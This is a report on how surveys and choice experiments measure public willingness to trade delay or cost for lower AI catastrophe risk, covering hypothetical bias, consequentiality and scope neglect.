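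Lundgren and Tallberg's larger experiment, from December 2025, covered seven countries. Its proposals for regulating AI varied in their objective (innovation or safety), who was in charge (governments or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). The researchers asked about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and introduced each topic with a balanced description of benefits and risks.

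The safety objective made the most difference. People chose about 56% of the proposals that prioritised safety and 44% of those that prioritised innovation. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps on who should regulate and at what level. But many pairs had the same objective on both sides, so choices between them didn't show which objective people preferred. If the objectives varied independently, people chose safety in about 62% of the pairs where the objectives differed, which is a clear preference, though a large minority of choices favoured innovation.

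The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant. People with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Officials who judge public opinion by the people they know could therefore underestimate the preference for safety if they mostly know people from these groups.

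As theory would predict, people who saw AI as riskier, more unpredictable or more likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, which is modest evidence of construct validity. However, the preference was about equally strong for the workplace, policing and warfare. People might have been applying a general principle that safety comes first, or responding to the word "safety" without thinking much about whether the danger was an unfair manager or an autonomous weapon.

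The proposals stated no amounts, so the same result is consistent with very different tradeoff rates. If respondents imagined that prioritising safety would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and delay new products by one year, a majority for safety would mean that most people would accept at least one year of delay per point. If they imagined a 10-year delay for the same cut, it would mean that most people would accept at least 10 years per point. Different respondents probably imagined different amounts, and some may not have imagined any.

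A larger sample would not help, because more responses to the same labels would only measure the 12-point gap more precisely.

Respondents also rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular proposals scored above the midpoint on average, so people who chose a safety proposal were not necessarily against one that prioritised innovation. A government that wants to know what the public would tolerate may learn more from these ratings than from the choices, since a proposal can lose most of its comparisons and still be acceptable to most people.

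### Packages with numbers

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians about tradeoffs between specific amounts of risk, delay and benefit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

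The survey also included a question, without amounts, on whether the government should prioritise managing risks or driving innovation. Managing risks received 72% of the answers, higher than the roughly 62% for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's comparisons. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the proposals in those comparisons could also differ in other ways, and the countries and wording were different.

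The 10-year result is the most informative of SARA's findings. Unlike a poll on whether AI is moving too fast, the question specified both a benefit and a drawback, and four in five people chose the same option. The result could help a government judge whether the public would accept any substantial delay. But a question about one combination of benefit and delay can't show how much delay people would accept for a smaller benefit.

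The invented logit equation with a rate of 10 years of delay per percentage point predicts that 80% would accept the 10-year delay, which matches SARA. It predicts that only 45% would accept a 50-year delay, because the drawback of waiting would then slightly outweigh the benefit of lower risk. On the 50-year question, the Australians were more willing to wait than the equation predicts.

How much more willing they were depends on the size of the majority, and Noetel's article does not give the percentage. If the model keeps its straight lines but takes new weights that fit both answers, the results would be:

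| Support for a 50-year delay | Implied years of delay per percentage point | Longest delay that half would accept for the 4.5-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 50 years |
| 55% | 13 | 57 years |
| 70% | 25 | 113 years |

All three rows are consistent with at least half of respondents backing the longer delay, but the rate in the last row is more than twice the rate in the first. Knowing the exact percentage would still not determine the rate, because the rates also depend on the assumption that every year of delay matters equally.

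That assumption is doubtful for such long delays. A 45-year-old will probably never see the benefits if they are delayed by 50 years, so another 50 years would make little difference to them personally. If people think mainly about their own lives, support should fall quickly over the first few decades of delay and then level off, but it might keep falling if they care about their grandchildren.

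Some respondents may not have minded the delay. Almost half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought AI was already good enough. If many Australians agree, they would choose the delay even if it did nothing to reduce the risk. Their answers would show that they don't want more powerful AI, but not what they would sacrifice for safety. A researcher could identify these people by seeing who chooses a package that has the delay but leaves the risk at 5%.

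Others may refuse to trade at all. As with the invented survey, support of 80% could come from half the sample always choosing the lower risk and the other half splitting 60 to 40 in favour of the delay. If the delay rose to 50 years and nearly everyone in the second half rejected it, a bare majority of the sample would still support the delay. The half who would not accept a 1% risk, even for very large benefits, could be the same people who always choose the lower risk. A simple check would be to compare each respondent's answers to the three questions.

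The answers to the 1% question also look odd beside the answers about delay. If respondents would split evenly on the bargain, the typical respondent values the benefits about as much as avoiding one percentage point of risk. By the straight-line calculation, that respondent would also wait at least 11 years to avoid one point. So solving climate change and living 20 years longer would be worth roughly as much to them as getting advanced AI a decade or two sooner. This is possible, but it seems low for such large and lasting benefits.

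One explanation is that the questions about delay resemble measures of willingness to pay. The 1% question describes benefits in return for a new risk, so it is closer to a measure of willingness to accept, which can be much higher. Respondents may also have doubted that AI would solve climate change, even though the question stated that it would.

Similar doubts could affect the 5% and 0.5% figures. Respondents who thought the true risk was far below 5%, or who doubted that a delay would make AI ten times safer, would have seen less reason to wait than the stated figures imply. Anyone using the results would also need to know what respondents took "catastrophe" to mean and over what period they thought the risk applied, since a 5% risk over a decade is much more urgent than a 5% risk over a century.

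### The comparison with airline safety

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) highlighted a different SARA result. It reported that 94% of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, while expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher.

The two risks are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. The risk of death in commercial aviation is about 1 in 30 million per flight, according to Noetel, and the industry has about 150 deaths a year. Expert estimates of the chance of a single AI catastrophe at any time before 2100 range from 2% to 12%. AI has no equivalent of a single flight, which lasts a few hours and carries a few hundred people, and an AI catastrophe could affect everyone.

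The figure of 4,000 appears to be a ratio of expected deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000, which is roughly the yearly toll if five full Dreamliners crashed every day, the image Noetel begins with. Expected deaths are a reasonable common unit, but the aviation total also depends on how much people fly. If people flew twice as much, deaths would double, although each passenger would be just as safe on any given flight.

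Other reasonable comparisons give very different multiples. The next table uses the lowest expert estimate, 2%, and the 1% risk from SARA's question about climate change and longer lives. The second and third rows are for a person who takes ten flights a year for 75 years.

| Risk from flying | Multiple for a 2% AI risk | Multiple for a 1% AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dying on one flight | 600,000 | 300,000 |
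| Dying on any of 750 flights | 800 | 400 |
| Dying on any of 750 flights, if an AI catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 80 | 40 |

Noetel's conclusion partly holds. Even in the most favourable comparison, the experts' lowest estimate is 80 times the risk from flying. If the forecasts are anywhere near right, the risk from AI is therefore fairly certain to be higher than the risk from flying, but it could be 80 times higher or 600,000 times higher.

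It is less clear that the public demands airline-level safety. If half of respondents rejected a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits, up to half may have accepted it. A 1% risk is at least 40 times the aviation level on every row of the table. If the other half did accept it, at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to match airline safety and accepted this much higher risk.

These people need not be confused. The aviation question involved no sacrifice, so they could express an ideal, whereas the 1% question included an enormous reward for accepting less safety. Many people also don't know how safe flying is, and may have taken "aviation standards" to mean regular inspections, trained staff and independent investigations of accidents. Someone who wants AI companies to have all of these may not support a limit of 1 in 30 million.

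One could also argue that the public would want AI to be safer than flying, because passengers choose to board a plane and benefit directly from the trip, whereas nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Starr's early work suggested that people tolerate much less risk when they haven't chosen it. A survey could test this for AI by asking about a specific numerical limit on risk and stating what people would have to give up to meet it.

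### Acceptable risk for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison because human driving is a familiar benchmark, with risks measured in the same units. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various accident risks. Some respondents judged the risks for self-driving cars, and others for cars with human drivers.

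Each tenfold increase in risk reduced acceptance by about the same number of percentage points. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. For half of respondents to regard the risk as broadly acceptable, which is a stricter standard, it would have to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

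Most people would probably agree that a new kind of car should be safer than the cars it replaces. The survey estimated how much safer, but the answer ranged from about 4 times to 100 times, depending on the meaning of "acceptable". A regulator would have to choose between these figures, and that is a policy decision the survey results can't settle.

Later evidence supports this finding, although it is not an exact replication of the original study. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three experiments with 4,566 participants and found that many people would be reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars were extremely safe. They attributed this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are twice as safe as the average driver will see no personal benefit in a car that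 is only 50% safer than average.

A question about accident rates alone also leaves out the deaths that occur while people wait for safer cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city and self-driving cars could halve this immediately. If the city waits until the cars are five times as safe as humans, deaths will eventually fall to 20 a year, but 50 more people will die in each year of waiting than if it had switched at once. People who ask for a car five times as safe may not have considered those deaths, and might settle for less if a survey described them.

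### What a choice experiment on AI catastrophe would add

Researchers could combine the strengths of these surveys by asking people to choose between AI packages in which the chance of catastrophe and the length of the delay vary independently. No one appears to have published such an experiment, although a recent or obscure one would be easy to miss. SARA comes closest, but its published results cover only a few fixed packages.

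A simple experiment could show one group SARA's cut from 5% to 0.5%, another a cut from 5% to 4%, and a third a cut from 0.5% to 0.05%, each with delays of 2, 10 and 50 years. If 80% accepted a 10-year delay for the first cut but only 40% did for the second, researchers could begin to estimate a tradeoff rate. The third cut, which is also tenfold but removes less than half a percentage point, would help them tell whether people respond to the percentage points removed or to the proportion of the risk removed. If support were close to 80% in all three groups, SARA's result would be good evidence that people dislike catastrophe but very little evidence of how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk.

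## Whether survey answers match real choices

The Australians who accepted a 10-year delay in the SARA survey did not have to wait for anything. People may choose differently when they have to live with the result, and economists call this difference hypothetical bias. Most of the evidence about it comes from experiments that compare what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the offer is real.

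### When the payment is real

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real payments. Across 83 comparisons, the ratio of hypothetical to real value had a mean of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35. Dividing a survey's figure by the mean ratio would cut it by about 60%, while dividing by the median would cut it by about a quarter.

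The mean and median differ so much because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. The lowest ratio was 0.76 and the highest was 25.08. Without the highest, the mean would fall to about 2.3 and the median would hardly move. Tiny payments can also produce extreme ratios. If people say they would pay $5 for a trinket and actually pay 50 cents, the ratio is 10, although the gap is only $4.50. Even balanced errors push the mean up. A survey that doubles the true value and one that halves it have ratios of 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

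Other reviews also found that people overstate what they would pay, though by varying amounts. List and Gallet (2001) covered 29 studies and found that people overstated by a factor of about three on average. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, covered 131 studies and found an average factor of almost two, according to Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, compiled 462 comparisons from 87 studies. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.11 and the median was 1.41. Where researchers had not tried to correct the bias, for instance by warning people about it, the mean was 2.52 and the median 1.58. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) looked only at consumer products and found an average overstatement of 21%.

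A typical survey overstates willingness to pay by about 40%. That error would be tolerable for many decisions, but a regulator usually has only one survey and cannot tell whether it is typical. In about one in ten of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues compiled, stated willingness to pay was roughly four or more times what people actually paid.

The amounts in these studies were also small. The median hypothetical payment in the set that Murphy and colleagues used was about $7, and the largest was $301. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, but stated payments twice as large as real ones when they say $32.50. If that trend continued, a survey in which households offered $200 a year for AI safety would greatly overstate what they would really pay. But part of the trend may be a statistical artefact, because exaggeration itself raises the hypothetical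 payment, so extending the trend to larger sums is risky.

Hypothetical bias seems to be smaller when people state what they would accept as compensation. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers in an experiment with containers of honey. *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods* (Liu and Tian) found that hypothetical answers were about 12% too low. This is some reason to think that the Australians who refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits were not exaggerating, although accepting such a risk is a very different decision from selling honey.

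### Comparisons with everyday behaviour

Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996), in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, reached a much more favourable result. They gathered 616 comparisons of survey values with values inferred from people's behaviour, drawn from 83 studies. The survey values were slightly lower on average, with a mean ratio of survey to inferred value of 0.89 and a median of 0.75.

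These results differ from those of the cash experiments partly because the survey values are compared with another estimate. Economists often value a lake or a park by what visitors spend to get there, including the value of their time. Suppose a visitor spends $20 on petrol and two hours on the road. If the economist values an hour at $10, the trip cost $40, and if an hour is worth $30, it cost $80. A survey value of $60 would look 50% too high against the first figure and 25% too low against the second. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a test of whether two imperfect methods agree, and use the term "criterion validity" only for tests against actual payments.

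The studies also covered different goods. Carson and colleagues looked at quasi-public goods, which people may already know well. Someone who visits a lake every summer, for example, has decided many times whether the trip is worth the money, while participants in a cash experiment may be considering the item for the first time.

Actual payments can also be a poor measure of what people value. When a charity asks for donations to protect a forest, people who value the forest may give nothing because they hope that others will pay. Their donations understate what the forest is worth to them, so survey answers look more inflated than they are. Hu also told Crane that the "real" payments in these studies come from experiments designed to imitate shopping or giving, and that participants sometimes know researchers are observing them.

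### When truthful answers pay

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, start from a different question, which is what answer would best serve a self-interested respondent. They argue that people have a reason to tell the truth in a single yes-or-no vote on a policy at a stated cost, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The respondent cares about the outcome and believes that the survey might influence it. Economists call such a survey consequential.
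2. A yes vote makes the policy more likely.
3. If the policy goes ahead, the respondent has to pay the stated cost, regardless of how they voted.
4. The vote affects nothing else, such as which other policies the government considers or what price it charges.

Suppose the policy is worth *v* dollars to the respondent and costs *c* dollars, and a yes vote raises the chance of the policy by *p*. Voting yes then changes the respondent's expected position by:

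*p* × (*v* − *c*)

If a respondent's answer has probability *p* of influencing whether a policy is adopted, the expected value of supporting it is positive if the policy is worth more to them than it costs and negative if it is worth less. The better answer is the same for any *p* above zero, so it is the same in an advisory survey with a small chance of influencing a government as in a binding referendum.

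If *p* is zero, all answers are equally good for the respondent, so the theory doesn't predict whether people will exaggerate, answer honestly or tick boxes at random. Carson and Groves accept that the standard economic model has no predictive power in some situations, including this one.

The argument explains less well why people would answer carefully. If a policy is worth $150 to someone and would cost them $200, and one vote changes the odds of it passing by one in a million, voting yes anyway costs them an expected 1/200 of a cent. That is too little to make anyone study a questionnaire. People have no selfish reason to lie in such a survey, but the quality of their answers still depends on their willingness to think.

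Many surveys depart from the simple vote, and each departure gives people a different reason to misreport their preferences:

| Format | Tempting strategy | Likely effect on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary donation | Say yes so that fundraising starts, then leave the paying to others | Values too high |
| New product | Say yes so that the product reaches the shops, then decide whether to buy it | Values too high |
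| Three or more packages, one of which will go ahead | Pick the better of the two likely winners instead of a favourite with no chance | Too little support for packages that seem unpopular |
| Several pairs of packages in a row | Reject an acceptable package in the hope of getting a cheaper one | Values too low |
| "What is the most you would pay?" | Name an extreme figure to influence the decision or the price | Values too high or too low |

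In studies of donations, part of the gap between survey answers and real choices may arise because hypothetical pledges overstate the value people place on a good and real donations understate it. Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, tested the theory in a field experiment in which people voted on providing a public good. Their results were consistent with the theory. They concluded that many earlier experiments provide little evidence about well-designed surveys, because those experiments used questions with no consequences or formats that rewarded strategic answers.

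Zawojska and Czajkowski, in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, sorted past tests by whether they met conditions of this kind. In a summary of that review, Zawojska (2016) reports that stated and true preferences did not diverge in the tests that met the conditions, but did in many of the others. This is encouraging, but defenders of surveys could also use the conditions to explain away bad results, since they can nearly always find one that a study failed to meet. Zawojska adds that the vast majority of field surveys do not satisfy the conditions, so the good results apply to a small share of the surveys that governments use.

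Choice experiments are a common exception to the single-vote format because they ask each person about many pairs of options. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau derived conditions under which people still have an incentive to answer a series of yes-or-no questions truthfully. Roughly, respondents must treat each choice as a separate vote that could decide the policy on its own. The paper also reports a field experiment in which some decisions were financially binding and others had no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without binding payments if they think their decisions have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

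The SARA question about delay satisfies some of these conditions better than one might expect. A delay to advanced AI works like a compulsory payment, because nobody could vote for it and then enjoy the technology early. The question does less well on the first condition, because few Australians are likely to believe that an academic survey of 933 people could delay AI development around the world by 10 years. If a state government asked residents about a specific safety rule, with a specific charge on their electricity bills, the question would much more plausibly be consequential.

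Researchers can also try to reward honesty when a survey will not influence any decision. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) describes a field test of one such method, choice-matching, for a public good. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Researchers pay each person partly for the accuracy of their prediction and partly for the average accuracy of people who gave the same answer. Someone who expects like-minded people to make the best predictions can expect to earn the most by answering truthfully. The payment can make a false answer costly, but it cannot help respondents who have never thought about AI risk work out what they would choose.

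### Surveys against real votes

The most direct test of a survey about public policy is to compare it with a real vote on the same policy. *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compared residents' survey answers about a proposal to supply public water to a Rhode Island village with the results of a binding referendum on it. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Since the test covered a single village, it could have missed a moderate gap.

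*Understanding the Consequences of Consequentiality* (Vossler and Watson, 2013) also compared survey answers with a public referendum. It found that the two corresponded once it accounted for whether respondents believed the survey could have consequences. This fits the theory, but the study did not assign that belief at random. People who trust their local government may be more likely to think it reads surveys, and may also differ in how honestly they answer or how they vote.

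Both tests compared overall support for one proposal, but a tradeoff rate depends on how much support changes when the risk, cost or delay changes. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that bias in the overall level of a response is a poor guide to bias in the effect of changing a condition. In one experiment it reanalysed, shoppers were 18 percentage points more likely to buy a yoghurt when the purchase was imaginary, but the imaginary setting altered the effect of a virtual-reality shop by less than a third as much, and that change was not statistically significant. In another, people dividing five euros gave away more when the money was imaginary. The estimated bias in the effect of the question's wording was larger and in the opposite direction, though imprecise.

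*Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with Swiss votes on citizenship. Until 2003, some municipalities voted by secret ballot on whether to give citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's origin, age, education and other characteristics. The researchers later showed similar descriptions to people from the same population and measured whether each characteristic had the same effect in the survey as in the real votes.

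The best design showed two applicants side by side, as a choice experiment does, and its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. This is strong evidence that conjoint experiments can identify what influences a vote, even when people might want to hide their prejudices. An error of 2 points would matter little for the 12-point preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found, but it would be half of a 4-point effect. Swiss voters also did not have to pay for their choices, so the test did not measure whether people take a hypothetical cost as seriously as a real one.

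Health researchers have run similar checks on choices that do affect people personally. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies of decisions such as vaccination and screening. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who went on to accept the service but only 52% of those who declined it. At those rates, if 20% of people actually accepted a vaccine, an experiment would predict that 56% would. The 52% figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 32% to 72%, and results varied widely between studies.

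Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, none of which tested whether the tradeoff rates matched real behaviour. If people take a hypothetical bill only half as seriously as a real one, a cut in risk worth $200 a year to them would appear to be worth $400. A choice between risk and delay involves no money, so the same error might not occur. People might discount a hypothetical catastrophe and a hypothetical wait equally, which would leave the tradeoff rate unchanged, or they might take the wait less seriously.

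### What carries over to AI

Researchers have no real choices about extinction to compare with survey answers, so they have to rely on tests of criterion validity from surveys about water, citizenship, vaccines and yoghurt. The argument for relying on these tests is that the likely causes of error are common to surveys in general. People exaggerate when doing so has no consequences for them, misreport when the format gives them a reason to, and answer carelessly when they think nobody will use their answers. Researchers can address these problems in a survey about AI much as they would in one about water. A vote on an AI safety rule with a household charge also has the same structure as the Rhode Island vote: a shared benefit, a compulsory payment and a yes-or-no decision.

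Hypothetical answers usually overstate willingness to pay, so surveys are better evidence that people would refuse to pay than that they would agree to. If most households in a survey refused to pay $50 a year for a safety rule, that would be fairly good evidence that they would refuse in reality. A survey in which most agreed to pay $500 would be much weaker evidence that they would accept the bill.

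One argument against expecting survey answers about AI risk to match real choices is that the tradeoffs are unfamiliar. The villagers in Rhode Island already used water every day, and the Swiss voters could picture an applicant as a neighbour, but few people have experience of a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a global disaster. Experience does not correct mistakes either, because a successful safety rule produces no visible event, so a household that paid for it would never learn whether the money was well spent.

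Another objection is that economists do not know why hypothetical bias varies. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of statistical model and will remain so until someone develops a comprehensive theory of the bias. Atozou and colleagues note that earlier reviews disagree even about whether the bias is smaller for private goods than for public ones. Three found that it was, one found no significant difference and one found the reverse. If reviewers cannot agree on how the bias differs between these types of goods, they cannot reliably predict it for human extinction.

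The second objection seems decisive against a numerical correction. Hypothetical payments in other studies were about twice the real ones, but that average comes from mostly small purchases and donations. A government that halved every stated value for AI safety would be applying the average to a good unlike any of them. The objection is weaker against a simple vote at a stated cost, because that format has performed well and the government only needs to know which side has a majority.

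### The nearest real choices about AI

Some ballot measures let people vote on how society uses AI. In 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied on risk-assessment tools, including statistical algorithms. About 56% voted against it. The vote was binding, but it shows little about attitudes to algorithms, because many people were voting on whether to keep cash bail.

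Local votes on data centres could be more useful. Support for a local ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey depended heavily on the alternative, but a ballot measure fixes the alternative. Researchers could survey residents a few weeks before the vote, using the exact wording of the measure and the official estimate of its cost, and compare the answers with the result. They would need to limit the comparison to people who voted, and a late campaign could change minds after the survey. Even a perfect match would mainly show that people accurately report their views on noise, jobs and electricity prices, and would not show how they value a lower chance of catastrophe.

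Another check uses real payments to measure the benefits people would lose. In experiments, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and told them the researchers would carry out the offer for a few of them, chosen at random. This gives their answers real consequences at a modest cost. The median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans the same kind of question about generative AI. Users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users, this comes to roughly $97 billion a year. Such a figure counts as a test against behaviour only if the researchers carry out some of the offers. They can do so with this method, but not in a survey about extinction.

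Researchers could use such experiments to check how much people value the AI tools they would give up in a tradeoff. Suppose people say in a survey that they would happily lose today's AI tools for a year in return for a small cut in risk, but the same people demand about $100 a month when offered money to stop using them. That would suggest that the survey understates how much the loss matters to them.

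Most proposals for delay would postpone future systems and leave existing ones in place, so the check does not cover the benefits at stake. Researchers cannot pay someone to give up a cancer treatment that does not exist yet. The offers also measure only individual choices. An office worker might demand $98 to stop using a chatbot because colleagues would keep theirs and work faster, but still vote for a rule that slowed the technology for everyone.

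## Scope neglect and how much sensitivity to expect

Without real choices to compare answers with, researchers can still test construct validity by checking whether answers change with the size of the risk. When answers change too little or not at all, economists call it scope neglect. Critics of contingent valuation often treat it as the method's main failing.

### What a weak response does to the numbers

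Suppose researchers ask one group of households what they would pay each year for a rule that cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the average answer is $50. They ask a second group about a cut of 1 percentage point, and the average is $65. With a large enough sample, this difference would be statistically significant, and the researchers could truthfully report that people would pay more for more safety. But the second group would pay only 30% more for a risk reduction ten times as large.

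Scope elasticity measures this response. It is the percentage change in stated value for a 1% change in the size of the good or risk. For large changes, researchers can calculate it from logarithms:

scope elasticity = log(65 / 50) / log(1 / 0.1) = 0.11

An elasticity of 1 means that payments rise in proportion to the benefit, and an elasticity of zero means that size makes no difference. To get a value per unit of risk, researchers divide the payment by the cut, as they do for the value of a statistical life:

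| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Average payment | Value per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (0.001) | $50 | $50,000 |
| 1 percentage point (0.01) | $65 | $6,500 |

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that costs each household $200 a year and cuts the risk by half a percentage point. At $50,000 per unit, the rule is worth $250 to a household and passes. At $6,500, it is worth $32.50 and fails. The public is the same in both cases, so the result depends largely on the size of the risk cut chosen for the questionnaire.

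Tradeoff rates in years have the same problem. If people would accept a 10-year delay for a 4.5-point cut in risk in one survey and for a 1-point cut in another, the implied rates are 2.2 and 10 years per percentage point.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity. When the risk reduction is ten times larger, the value per unit falls by a factor of about 7.7 if the elasticity is 0.11, about 3 if it is 0.5, and only 1.3 if it is 0.9. A factor of 3 might be tolerable for a broad judgment about policy.

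### Internal and external tests

In an internal scope test, each respondent values several sizes of the same good. In an external test, different groups value different sizes, as in the invented survey. The external test is stricter because respondents see only one size and have no earlier answer to adjust. In an internal test, someone who has just offered $50 for a small cut knows to name a higher figure for a large one, even if the $50 was arbitrary.

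Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1980s that economists had missed scope neglect because they relied on internal tests. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replies that internal tests can reveal more than a wish to be consistent. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They clearly weren't just assuming that more water was better. However, they were responding to a described consequence, which is easier than responding to a number.

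Whether an external or internal test matters more depends on how a government would use the survey. In a contingent valuation survey about a single safety rule, each person sees only one cut in risk, so the relevant test is external. Choice experiments show each person several risk levels side by side, so they include an internal test. People usually look more sensitive to risk in choice experiments, but some of that sensitivity may come from seeing the numbers together.

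### The bird study

The best-known external test came out of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon expected the government to use contingent valuation to calculate the damages, and it paid a team of economists to investigate the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 adults recruited in two Atlanta-area shopping malls. Respondents were told that migratory waterfowl were dying in waste-oil ponds along a flyway through the middle of the country, that wire nets over the ponds would save the birds, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year.

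The researchers randomly gave people one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. They excluded 29% of the answers, mainly because people gave no figure or refused to pay as a protest. These are the results for the rest:

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
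| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The means for the smallest and largest numbers of birds imply a scope elasticity of 0.02. Answers varied widely between people, but a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the elasticity no higher than about 0.1. A larger sample would therefore probably not have shown adequate sensitivity to the number of birds. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

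The design has weaknesses. Respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves in 10 to 12 minutes, some of them on benches in the mall. The questionnaire also gave the number of birds as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the flyway's 8.5 million. Anyone who focused on the percentages instead of the counts would have seen three small and fairly similar amounts.

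Carson reanalysed the data after trimming extreme answers and found a statistically significant effect. The fitted equation was roughly:

payment = $47.50 + $8.50 × percentage of the bird population saved

This equation implies that a household would pay about $47 to save almost no birds and about $64 to save 2% of the population, so the elasticity is still only about 0.07. Carson also reanalysed a smaller study in which 87 people answered the same questions while thinking aloud. Removing the two highest answers put the three averages in the expected order, at $54, $62 and $88, with an elasticity of about 0.11. Both reanalyses weaken the claim that people ignored the number of birds entirely, but the answers still can't be used to work out what a bird is worth.

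Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, gave a different defence of the respondents in a foreword to the 2010 edition. He argued that an external test is harder than shopping because shoppers can compare the alternatives in front of them. This is a fair reason not to call the respondents irrational, but it does not help a regulator who needs a value for one particular quantity.

### Embedding

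Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, studied a related problem, which they called embedding. They asked three groups by telephone about public services that fitted inside one another. The first group said what they would pay for better environmental services in general, then how much of that total should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much should go to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third was asked only about rescue equipment and personnel. These were the mean answers:

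| Service | First group (66 people) | Second group (78 people) | Third group (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

*Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* (Nickerson, 1995) points out that the data contain two different embedding effects. One appears along the bottom row, where the value of rescue equipment ranges from $14 to $123 depending on what people considered first. Economists expect some of this variation, because a person who has already set aside money for a broad programme has less left to spend and may see less need for an extra part of it.

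The other effect appears in each group's first answer. On average, people offered $136 for all environmental services, $152 for one part of them and $123 for a part of that part. In this external scope test, the broadest service should have received the highest value. The groups were so small that the differences could easily be chance. Critics also objected that people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to think of disaster preparedness. The median offers were $50, $50 and $25, so the typical respondent did offer less for the smallest service.

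Kahneman and Knetsch also repeated an older finding that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson measured the bars in the original graph and found a difference of about 50%, which is more than "slightly" but still seems small for a whole province. Carson also found that nobody had published a statistical test of the difference.

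Embedding would be a particular problem for a government that asked separately about safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If people answered about $100 each time because they were thinking of AI safety in general, adding the answers would give $300 for a package they might value at $120.

### Small changes in the risk of death

Surveys about AI risk usually ask about probabilities rather than quantities such as birds or lakes. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed every contingent valuation study they could find since 1980 that gave respondents a numerical health risk. Hammitt summarises the results in an essay in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Of the 25 studies, only 14 reported how willingness to pay varied with the size of the risk reduction.

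| Type of risk | Studies | Larger cut had a significantly different value | Value was proportional to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Nonfatal | 6 | 5 | 0 |

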